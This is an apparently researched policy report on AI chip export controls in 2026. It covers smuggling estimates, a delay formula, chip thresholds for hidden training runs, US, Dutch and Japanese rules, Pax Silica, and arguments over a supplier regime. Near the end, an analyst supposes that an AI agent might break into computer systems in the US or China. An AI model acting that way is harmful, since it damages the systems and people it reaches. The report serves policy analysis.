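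The response times are measured from different kinds of events, so they are only roughly comparable, but in each case members took years to deal with a gap. The harms are also uncertain, because some of the damage would have happened without the leak.

Permitted leakage is easier to manage than smuggling. A government that licenses a sale knows the buyer and the quantity, can attach conditions, and can refuse the next order. Licensed sales can still do a lot of damage, as the ball-bearing machines sold to the Soviet Union probably did. But cutting them may push buyers towards smugglers. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, Washington gave Chinese buyers more reason to smuggle when it restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025. Lifting the restriction seemed at first to reduce demand on the grey market. A ban may therefore keep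 out fewer goods than it covers.

### Threshold goods and cumulative goods

Some goods are of little use to a buyer below a certain amount, and that amount can be small. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The figures allow for losses during manufacture. They are higher for material that needs more processing, such as 10 tonnes for natural uranium.

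Plutonium is therefore a threshold good. A leak of 8 kilograms may give a state its first bomb, which the regime exists mainly to prevent. Stopping 99 per cent of a large flow would achieve little if the remaining 1 per cent exceeded 8 kilograms.

Even so, inspectors can't promise to catch everything. In 1977 an advisory group gave the IAEA numerical goals for how much diverted material inspectors should be able to detect, how quickly, with what probability, and with what rate of false alarms. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that the group offered these as provisional guidelines, not requirements. The goals still allowed for some missed diversions and false alarms.

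The equipment for making bomb material is different, because a centrifuge plant with half as many machines takes about twice as long to enrich the same amount of uranium. American protests to Pakistan's suppliers could therefore be worth making even though they didn't stop the programme.

Computing power is mostly a cumulative good, meaning its value grows with the amount held. Baker and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that small differences in computing power tend to go with small differences in model performance. A country with more chips can also support more AI companies and run more copies of its models. A smuggled shipment of a thousand chips helps the buyer, but unlike 8 kilograms of plutonium, it doesn't by itself defeat a policy of denial.

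### How much delay a leaky embargo leaves

For a cumulative good, a simple formula estimates how far controls set a target back:

delay in years = ln(U/A) / ln(g)

Here U is the computing power the target would have without controls, A is what it actually has, g is the factor by which its computing power grows each year, and ln is the natural logarithm. The delay is the time A takes to grow to U. After t years the target has A × gᵗ, and setting that equal to U and solving for t gives the formula.

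If controls leave the target with a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and its computing power grows 2.5-fold each year, then U/A is 4 and the delay is 1.386 divided by 0.916, or about 1.5 years. These inputs are illustrative. The next table keeps the growth rate at 2.5 and changes only A.

| A as a share of U | Delay |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 months |
| 75% | 4 months |
| 50% | 9 months |
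| 25% | 18 months |
| 10% | 2.5 years |
| 5% | 3.3 years |
| 1% | 5 years |

Each halving of A adds nine months of delay, so an embargo that lets through half of what the target wants still has some effect. But a leak of a given size helps the target most when the embargo is tight. The target gains 21 months if its share rises from 1 to 5 per cent, but only one month if it rises from 50 to 54 per cent.

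The growth rate matters as much as the size of the leak. If growth were 1.5 times a year rather than 2.5, the same fourfold gap would be worth 3.4 years instead of 1.5 years. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* supports 2.5 as a recent figure. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5 times a year from 2024.

However, these are new sales, not the total stock, and they are not specific to China. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Their share had been falling, so their stock was probably growing more slowly than the world's. If it only doubled each year, closing a fourfold gap would take two years. China would then have only the computing power it would have had at the start without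 restrictions, and an unrestricted China would have moved further ahead.

A slow response also does more damage when sales are growing fast. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year for six years, about as long as the response to the Toshiba and Kongsberg sales took, they would be more than 200 times larger by the end. Growth that fast may not last, but a chip regime probably has less time to fix its mistakes than CoCom had.

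Nobody can observe U, because it describes a China that never faced controls. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which argued that selling China Nvidia's H200 chip would erode the American lead, provides a rough substitute. It estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China, counting 8-bit operations, a common measure of AI chip speed. With unlimited H200 sales, the ratio was 4 in its most cautious case. If American supply were the same in both cases, the sales would give China about five times as much new computing power, which the formula converts into a delay of 1.8 years. This is close to the illustrative example, but it covers only one year's production and assumes an embargo without smuggling. The institute's other cases imply larger gaps, though in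 some of them exports to China also reduce American supply.

### What a particular leak costs

The formula can also estimate how much one leak shortens the delay. This requires only the target's holdings with and without the leak, not a figure for U. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, on top of roughly 1.2 million that China had bought legally or made itself. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) At a growth rate of 2.5, the smuggled chips shortened the delay by almost six months. The reduction ranges from three to eleven months across Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

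Permitted sales could shorten the delay more. The American rule of January 2026 might allow as many as 2 million H200s to go to China, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so sales on that scale would more than double the stock that China had at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, and take almost ten months off the delay. That is an upper limit, because buyers might not use the full allowance and China's stock would be growing in the meantime. It also assumes that imported chips add to Chinese production instead of replacing it. The Institute for Progress thinks they would add to it, since Chinese factories can't meet demand.

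### What the delay formula leaves out

Chinese companies can rent chips that never enter China. American rules generally permit this, with some restrictions. Epoch AI's ownership and smuggling figures exclude this rented computing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access a path of least resistance for buyers who want to get around the controls.

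Nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know how much computing Chinese firms rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an online post, estimates that they could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. On the same assumptions as before, the low figure would shorten the delay by four months and the high figure by nearly two years, which is more than the whole delay in the first example. These bounds are loose, but if the true amount is near the upper bound, counting chips inside China misses most of the leakage. Rented computing is at least easier to stop, because a cloud company can cut off access, while smuggled chips are hard to recover.

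The formula also assumes that a given amount of computing power does the same work every year. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so a target may reach a given capability well before its computing power catches up. Newer hardware can have a similar effect. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. If the target benefited fully from that improvement, a fourfold gap would put it about eleven months behind. A target stuck with older chips might not benefit, in which case the gap would be wider than the chip count suggests.

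Chips with the same rated speed are not equally useful either. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Counting Chinese chips at their rated speed therefore overstates A and makes the delay look shorter than it is.

### How many ungoverned chips are enough

Verification has a different problem, because an agreement might forbid any unmonitored training run above a certain size. For that purpose computing power becomes a threshold good, much like plutonium. The number of chips needed for one run is:

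chips = total operations / (operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds available)

A run of 5×10²⁶ operations needs about 160,000 chips to finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. This assumes that each chip is rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, so that it performs about 3.1×10²¹ operations in that time.

The size of the run matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known training run. The other inputs are round, illustrative numbers. The assumed speed is close to an H100's rating for 16-bit arithmetic. The chip is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so a developer that trained entirely in that format would need closer to 80,000 chips.

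One owner can assemble 160,000 chips. By Epoch AI's count, the largest AI data centre had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 200,000 the following February. The 160,000 chips needed for the run are only about 0.8 per cent of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, take as the world total, so a regime could keep track of 99 per cent of all chips and still miss enough for the run. Baker and colleagues warn that a small fraction of the world's computing power could fall within a verification system's margin of error. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips are unaccounted for, enough for six such runs if one owner had them all.

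Whether inspectors could find the chips depends heavily on the size of the forbidden run. Several proposed agreements would ban runs above a set limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations depending on the proposal. The next table uses the same assumptions about chips and time, with detection prospects from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Size of run (operations) | Chips needed for 90 days | Prospects of finding them at one site |
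|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | Poor; the site looks much like an ordinary building |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | Poor to uncertain; satellites may miss it |
| 5×10²⁶ | 160,000 | Good, though not certain if the owner hides it |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | Good, though not certain if the owner hides it |

Data centres become detectable in satellite images at around 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use about 10 megawatts and need large, distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel. This threshold rests on one analysis, in which an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but an owner might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000.

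With fewer hidden chips, a training run also takes longer. The run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP would take a year with 40,000 chips and four years with 10,000, which gives inspectors more time to find the site or hear from someone who worked there. A verification regime can therefore tolerate small hidden sites more easily than large ones if it keeps looking for them.

### The same chips in many hands

The 160,000 chips are much less worrying if 1,600 owners have 100 each. One owner working alone would need almost 400 years to finish the run. To finish it in 90 days, all 1,600 would have to agree to take part, use compatible software and exchange results continually during training, and any of them could report the scheme.

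A single buyer who gathered the chips in one place would need a building with around 160 megawatts of power and enough cooling to match. But someone who collected 8 kilograms of plutonium from several holders could store it in an ordinary room.

But a single owner can spread chips across many buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that a developer could split a large training run between several data centres, none of which would look suspicious on its own. A government with sixteen hidden sites of 10,000 chips each would not have to persuade separate owners to cooperate. It would still have to connect the sites well enough to train one model, which is becoming easier as distributed training improves. Inspectors therefore need to know who controls the chips and how they are connected, as well as where they are.

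Epoch AI estimates that five American companies now hold about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so a regime could cover most of it by dealing with a few firms. Each of those firms has enough for many large runs, but they are known and have a lot to lose. The remainder is harder to deal with, because a moderately large secret owner could look like many small legitimate ones.

One response is to monitor far smaller groups of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes monitoring any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, one ten-thousandth of the number in the worked example. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and on the same assumptions 16 chips would take about five years to reach that limit. The low threshold leaves a wide margin in case algorithms improve or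 owners combine their clusters.

It would also mean inspecting far more people. By Baker and colleagues' figures, about 48 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 16 H100s. The proposed treaty defines AI chips as specialised chips, so it might not cover gaming cards, but then anyone who could train AI on gaming cards could evade the treaty.

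## The Western coalition on AI chips in 2026

At the start of December 2026, no supplier regime like CoCom or the Australia Group existed for AI chips. The United States licensed exports of the chips, including many made abroad, while the Netherlands and Japan licensed sales of the equipment that chip factories need, each under its own law. A US-led initiative called Pax Silica had brought together governments that wanted secure AI supply chains, but it issued no export rules. Congress was preparing to vote on bills that would tighten the American controls and press allies to match them.

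### American controls on chips

The current controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) updated the equipment rules a year later, alongside a separate update for chips. BIS said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) brought more foreign-made items under American licensing.

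In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration tried to extend chip licensing to the whole world through the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the new global licence requirements for advanced chips and the controls on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of closed AI models. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates resented being in the second tier, which they thought would keep them at least a generation behind the best chips.

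The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, but did not formally rescind it for another eighteen months. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that exporters were unsure in the meantime which parts still applied. The framework would have given the coalition something like grades of membership, although Washington alone would have assigned them.

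The United States has also loosened its policy on chip sales to China. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include certification that enough chips remain for American buyers, third-party testing in the United States, and checks on customers and remote users. The United States still bars sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China. In CoCom's terms, an H200 licence is an exception, but America's partners today have no say in it, whereas CoCom members could object to each other's exceptions.

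The H200 trade seems to have stopped for now. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia told investors it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China. Nvidia had still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries. BIS restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide a large amount of computing power to firms headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or another country under an American arms embargo. Installed chips can also need a licence if their owner starts using them this way. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems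 that online shops and social media companies run.

The threshold is 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, or about 750 H100 or H200 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. This is strict compared with what the largest models need. On the previous section's assumptions, 750 of these chips would take more than fifty years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. But the threshold applies to one data centre or to several that share work over a network. A Chinese company could apparently still rent smaller amounts from many unconnected sites, which would be awkward for training one large model but might be good enough for running existing ones.

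The rule also depends on what the exporter knows. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and their owners, and to treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. A data centre in Malaysia therefore has to check its customers to an American standard, whatever Malaysian law requires. China's foreign ministry called this "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

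### Dutch and Japanese controls on equipment

China can make up for chips it cannot buy by making more of its own, but its factories still rely on foreign machines. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other essential equipment. No other country backed the American controls of October 2022 at first, although the Atlantic Council describes them as coordinated with the Netherlands and Japan. Those two governments introduced their own equipment controls during 2023.

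These controls are aligned only in the sense that three governments restrict similar goods. The Dutch and Japanese governments write their own lists and issue their own licences. They also permit a lot of trade. Chinese customers accounted for 29.1 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025, about €9.5 billion, and the company expects about 20 per cent in 2026. Much of the current argument is over deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, which are less advanced than ASML's best models but still useful for making AI chips.

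### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 under Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs. It covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. In 2026, the Atlantic Council counted eleven signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

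Pax Silica's members seem to have been chosen for what they can contribute. Japan and South Korea make chips and equipment, Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the Emirates have energy and money to invest. Pax Silica offered India, Singapore and the Emirates a better position than the earlier Diffusion Framework, which had put all three in its second tier. Signatories also get help buying American AI products.

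Two of the most important suppliers have not signed Pax Silica, although several governments with money and electricity have. The Netherlands, which licenses ASML's exports, attended the founding summit but has chosen to remain a non-signatory partner despite repeated American invitations to sign. Taiwan, where factories make many of the most advanced AI chips, is also a non-signatory partner.

Ten of the eleven signatories, all except Sweden, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the full text. It mostly sets out a "common understanding" of what the signatories want to protect. This includes goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains if their theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. It also includes the ports, networks and power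 supplies on which those chains depend. (The text refers to AI as "super intelligence", the American government's new name for it, and a footnote explains that some participants mean artificial intelligence.)

The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department's summary lists five proposed groups, including one on supply chain cooperation and one on security and resilience.

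The declaration's signatories affirmed that protecting these technologies is "a shared endeavor" and reaffirmed the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies", which leaves each government with its own policy. The text has no control list or licensing requirement and doesn't mention China. One of the five working groups could eventually draft common rules, but none has that as its stated task. Some press accounts make the declaration sound more binding than it is. Business Today, for example, reports that it "commits signatories to strengthening safeguards" against theft and illicit transfer.

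Signing the declaration gave Singapore little protection from American export controls. It signed on a Sunday, and on the Monday BIS published the remote access rule, which also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS wrote in the rule that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Shipments to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. Shipments to Singapore's own companies still need a licence, even though its government had just joined the United States in promising to protect the same technology.

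### The MATCH Act and the Dutch objection

A bipartisan group of US senators introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) in April 2026 to bring allied equipment controls closer to America's. Under the bill, American officials would negotiate with the main supplier countries for a fixed period, which UA.News' *Premier Holandii krytykuje amerykański MATCH Act*, relaying Politico, gives as 150 days. If an ally had not matched the American controls by then, the administration would apply them directly to that country's firms.

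This would mean that if the Netherlands kept licensing immersion machines for a Chinese factory that the United States had designated, ASML would need American permission as well. Earlier versions would also have banned firms from servicing restricted machines already in China. The current version only requires them to get American permission, according to Eastland. That would still give the United States significant power, because these machines need regular maintenance. ASML earned about a quarter of its 2025 sales from servicing and upgrades worldwide.

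The Dutch government told Politico in November that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 2 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" while visiting Paris, according to Reuters, as cited in Chen (2026), *US bid to extend China tech curbs*. Chen's article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in playing up the quarrel, but other outlets also reported Jetten's objection.

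Jetten objected mainly that each country should set its own export policy. He also said the bill was unnecessary because suitable rules and agreements already existed. He planned to write to Congress, as Dutch members of parliament had already done. According to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026), their letter argued that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wanted to protect.

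Other Europeans supported the Dutch. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that there was "no leakage" from Europe. The French trade minister said all the EU's instruments remained available but Paris would not react impulsively. None of them argued that China should be free to buy without restriction.

ASML's sales to China give the Dutch a commercial reason to object. But European governments raised the same constitutional objection to the American pipeline ban of 1982, when they were members of CoCom and had accepted a common embargo. Unlike that ban, the MATCH Act allows time for talks first, though an ally that knows what will happen if the talks fail may not consider them much of a negotiation.

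### The Chip Security Act

Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for tracking the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad, or for monitoring the buyer's inventory, to prevent their diversion to China and other countries of concern. Commerce could choose a hardware-enabled mechanism, built into the chips, which would apply in addition to export licensing. An inventory check could be much weaker, perhaps only an auditor comparing serial numbers with a list.

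Even a reliable location check would mainly help keep chips out of restricted countries. It could show that a chip sold to a Malaysian data centre was still in Malaysia, but not whether the data centre was renting it to a Chinese company, or what that company was training. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that controls on hardware alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI because the technology has outgrown them.

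Nvidia and other firms in an industry group had argued that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, however, Nvidia announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The program can show where the chips are, so that American officials can audit them. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but leaves open whether it would work against an owner who wanted to hide the chips, since a smuggler has a strong incentive to disable the software or keep the machines offline.

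Neither bill was law in early December. Eastland reports, citing people familiar with private negotiations, that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach both to the annual defence bill. A third measure to be attached, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access by Chinese AI firms. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for over half a century.

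The bills could still change. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the same annual package. The politics had shifted by late 2026, partly because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led a company suspected of diverting chips.

### How many chips get through

The best available estimate of smuggling is still Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The estimate is probabilistic because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and the upper bound of its range is more than five times the lower bound. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 35 per cent of computing power in China, but the range is consistent with a share anywhere from a fifth to well over half.

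Individual cases can't narrow the range much, but they show how the chips move. One route was for a Chinese company to buy through a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, describes concern that companies had obtained Blackwell chips this way without licences. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) stated that firms with a Chinese parent need a licence wherever they are, and that its decision not to enforce the Diffusion Framework had never changed this. BIS traces the requirement to 2023. If exporters misunderstood it, they may have thought some of these sales were legal.

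Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud firm, is at the centre of the Nvidia scandal. It rented computing power in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese companies, a form of remote access that American rules generally permitted until November. American officials suspect that it also diverted chips to China. Epoch AI's smuggling figure would cover any chips diverted to China, but not those used remotely.

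The American government was slow to act on its suspicions. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, cite unnamed sources who say that President Trump approved action against suspected diversion three times in 2026 and that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, stalled it. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The press release for the remote access rule supports this account of a split within the administration, because in it BIS (2026) attributed its own rule, unusually, to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

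Later in November, the administration put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names foreign firms that need special licences to receive American goods. But the export control specialist Chris McGuire said the listing "has ZERO effect" because it left out the key provision, according to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026). CoCom's members also waited on Washington's interagency disputes, but that delay held up sales, while the delay over Megaspeed let them continue.

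### How much China makes for itself

Outside supply is harder for the coalition to control than smuggling, because customs enforcement cannot stop a Chinese factory from selling to a Chinese customer. As a rough measure of that supply, the Institute for Progress' 21-to-1 estimate for 2026 puts Chinese output at a little under 5 per cent of the new computing power the United States would get, assuming no American sales to China and no smuggling.

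This was a forecast, and the institute's case against selling China H200s is stronger the less China can make for itself. But counting chips at their rated speed probably overstates what the Chinese ones can do. Chinese production would come close to replacing what the controls deny only if the figure were several times too low. The figure also depends on the equipment controls, since Chinese factories could presumably make more chips if they could buy and maintain more foreign machines. The argument with the Dutch therefore matters to AI chip policy, even though the Netherlands doesn't make any of these chips.

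### Which parts of a supplier regime exist

The coalition's members have strong national licensing systems, but very little connects those systems. The table compares the coalition's arrangements with the older regimes' rules.

| Feature | Does the coalition have it? | What exists instead |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control list | In part | The Wassenaar list, which Russia can stop members from updating, and similar national and EU lists on top of it |
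| No-undercut rule | No | American pressure on allies, which the MATCH Act would increase |
| Exchange of refusals | Only for items on the Wassenaar list | Whatever governments choose to tell each other privately |
| Admission rule | No | Invitations to Pax Silica, and American licence waivers for countries with equivalent controls |

The list is the most developed of these. The EU now controls many of the same AI chips as the United States, and Dutch and Japanese equipment controls overlap with American ones. But these governments have not all accepted a single written list, and each can change its own without asking the others, as the United States did in January 2026 when it relaxed its policy on the H200.

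The lack of a no-undercut rule matters most for equipment, where suppliers in several countries compete. If the Netherlands refused an order, a Japanese firm could take it without Japan's government having to consult the Dutch. Officials may well consult each other in such cases, but they have announced no duty to do so. The MATCH Act wouldn't create one either. It would require allies to follow American refusals without requiring the United States to follow theirs.

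Nobody has set out what a government must do to join the coalition, because it is not a definite organization. Pax Silica is open to countries that fill a gap in the supply chain, and it has no published test of their export controls comparable to the Australia Group's. The American waivers have such a test, but the US government decides who passes, and countries that qualify get no vote on what the controls should be.

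## The case for and against starting with the West alone

The United States and its partners each issue their own export licenses for chips and chipmaking equipment, so they still have to decide whether to form a supplier regime and whom to admit. Some specialists want a formal group now, with other countries joining later. Others prefer narrow, informal controls, or would include China from the start. Some also argue that denying China this technology speeds up the growth of its own industry, which would count against an embargo however many suppliers joined it.

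### Founding a group now

In 2022 Wolf and Weinstein nicknamed their proposed group "CoCom's daughter". Unlike the Wassenaar Arrangement, it would not face a Russian veto, and it could aim controls at China, which Wassenaar's founding document doesn't allow.

Until 2022, most allied governments also had little legal power to control items that weren't on a regime's list. They changed their laws after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Wolf and Weinstein wanted to make that change permanent. Each member of the new group would need the power to control unlisted items and to target particular countries, buyers and uses.

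They expected a group to fail if it tried to do everything at once. Willing governments would first sign a document recording the controls they had already adopted on Russia. They would then agree on a charter and quickly pass one new control to show that the group worked, probably on unlisted goods for military users in countries under arms embargoes. This group would start with an easy rule, unlike the founders Downs, Rocke and Barsoom describe, who start with the strictest rule they can agree on.

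Members would trade more freely with one another, and most American extraterritorial controls would no longer apply to exports from their territory. If the Netherlands joined and applied the agreed rules, ASML would deal only with Dutch licensing officials, and the Dutch government would have helped write the rules. This would answer much of Prime Minister Jetten's objection to the MATCH Act. Wolf made the case again to a Senate committee in February 2023, in testimony excerpted as *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*.

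Wolf and Weinstein warned that informal cooperation would fade unless governments built it into their laws and routines. So far they look partly right. The EU has since matched some American chip controls without a new group, but the United States and the Netherlands are quarrelling over equipment. A standing committee might have settled that dispute earlier, but only if the United States had been willing to use it. In 1982 the Reagan administration imposed its pipeline ban without CoCom, even though CoCom had been meeting for three decades.

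Bhandari (2024), in *COCOM 2.0*, proposes a forum where governments would discuss controls before issuing them. He writes that allies may now learn of an American rule only after the Commerce Department has made it. He would let chip companies attend as observers, since they know which specifications a customer could work around. He would also admit countries that don't make chipmaking equipment, because Chinese firms may have bought chips through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore. Some American chip companies' sales there rose fivefold in a year.

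Each of these additions has a drawback. Bhandari admits that a larger forum would take longer to decide, and targeted firms would probably stockpile in the meantime. Companies that attend as observers would learn of a coming restriction while they could still sell to the customers it would cut off. Bhandari doesn't set out a voting rule, but if the forum worked by consensus, a country with no chip industry could block controls on chips. If that country adhered to the controls without joining the forum, its customs officers would help enforce them, but it would have no vote.

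Any such group also depends on the United States continuing to offer its partners something in return. At a press conference on 20 November 2026, Trump said he would ban American firms from building data centres abroad, though he admitted he had not yet discussed this with his advisers. According to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, he also suggested that exporting advanced chips had been "destructive" because it helped other countries catch up. If he acted on this, governments that had joined a coalition to get American chips and data centres would have much less reason to follow its rules.

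### Keeping controls narrow and informal

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno advise Washington against founding a new CoCom. Their first concern is that controls grow. The Biden administration promised a "high fence" around a "small yard", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. But it tightened its chip rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024, when it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that AI systems need. A former official told them that keeping the yard small had been a daily fight.

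They identify several pressures that expand American export restrictions on China. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian firms and the armed forces to share technology, so American officials can find a military reason to restrict almost any advanced Chinese company. Crises also lead to new restrictions. After a Chinese spy balloon flew over the United States in 2023, Washington added six Chinese aerospace firms to the Entity List. Politicians in both parties can also gain by accusing an administration of being soft on China, while few voters notice a lost export licence.

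Their second concern is trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the chairman of the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix said that if his company gave up the Chinese market, "we won't be able to recover." The Soviet Union was much easier to embargo. As Marks (2023) points out, the Soviet bloc had largely cut itself off from Western trade, so CoCom had less trade to restrict.

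China can also retaliate in ways that Moscow could not. It supplies most of the world's gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and has repeatedly restricted exports of such minerals. In November 2026 its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the newest American curbs, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later that month.

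Lind and Mastanduno conclude that a formal regime would make allies choose sides, or appear to. South Korea might decline to join, and the United States would then have to tolerate a large gap in the regime or punish an ally. Informal cooperation lets South Korea do much of what the United States wants without announcing that it has joined an alliance against its biggest customer.

Some of the evidence offered for an informal arrangement supports a more formal one. Because Washington negotiated with each government separately, it announced controls before its partners did, and Chinese firms used the interval to stockpile chips, lithography machines and chemicals. CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once. American controls also grew quickly without a formal regime, but in CoCom, European pressure helped to shorten the embargo list during the 1950s. This suggests that allies with a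 vote can restrain the strictest member.

A narrow group can also be formal. The members could agree on a short list of chips and equipment, and require unanimity to add anything to it. CoCom met regularly and kept a low profile, but a low profile would be harder to keep with chips. ASML and Nvidia have to tell their shareholders when they lose a large market, so Beijing would soon work out which governments had agreed to what.

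### Bringing the rival in from the start

The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group while still under CoCom's embargo. The United States was therefore able to treat a rival as a partner on one technology and a target of controls on others, and it could do the same with China. The Soviet Union had also become a potential exporter of nuclear technology, as China is becoming with AI chips. If the Soviet Union had stayed outside the group, it could have sold nuclear plants on easier terms and attacked the rules as a Western cartel.

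Moscow was still interested in such arrangements near the end of the Cold War, when Soviet officials approached several European countries about a joint regime to control the technology of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, according to the National Academies. East and West both wanted to keep these weapons out of regional conflicts, even though they still had large arsenals aimed at each other.

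The nuclear suppliers' agreement of 1975 asked little of the Soviet Union, whose own weapons plants stayed closed to inspectors. A regime that verified how AI chips are used would have to cover Chinese data centres, and China would presumably insist that it cover American ones too. Such a regime would be closer to arms control between rivals than to the nuclear suppliers' agreement.

The dialogue that the United States and China announced in late September 2026 is the most obvious opening. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. According to China's account, reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the two governments would discuss AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

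The incident channel is the most concrete part. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). A verification regime would need similar national offices with the authority to find out what AI companies are doing. But an incident channel relies on each government's word, and neither side has offered inspections.

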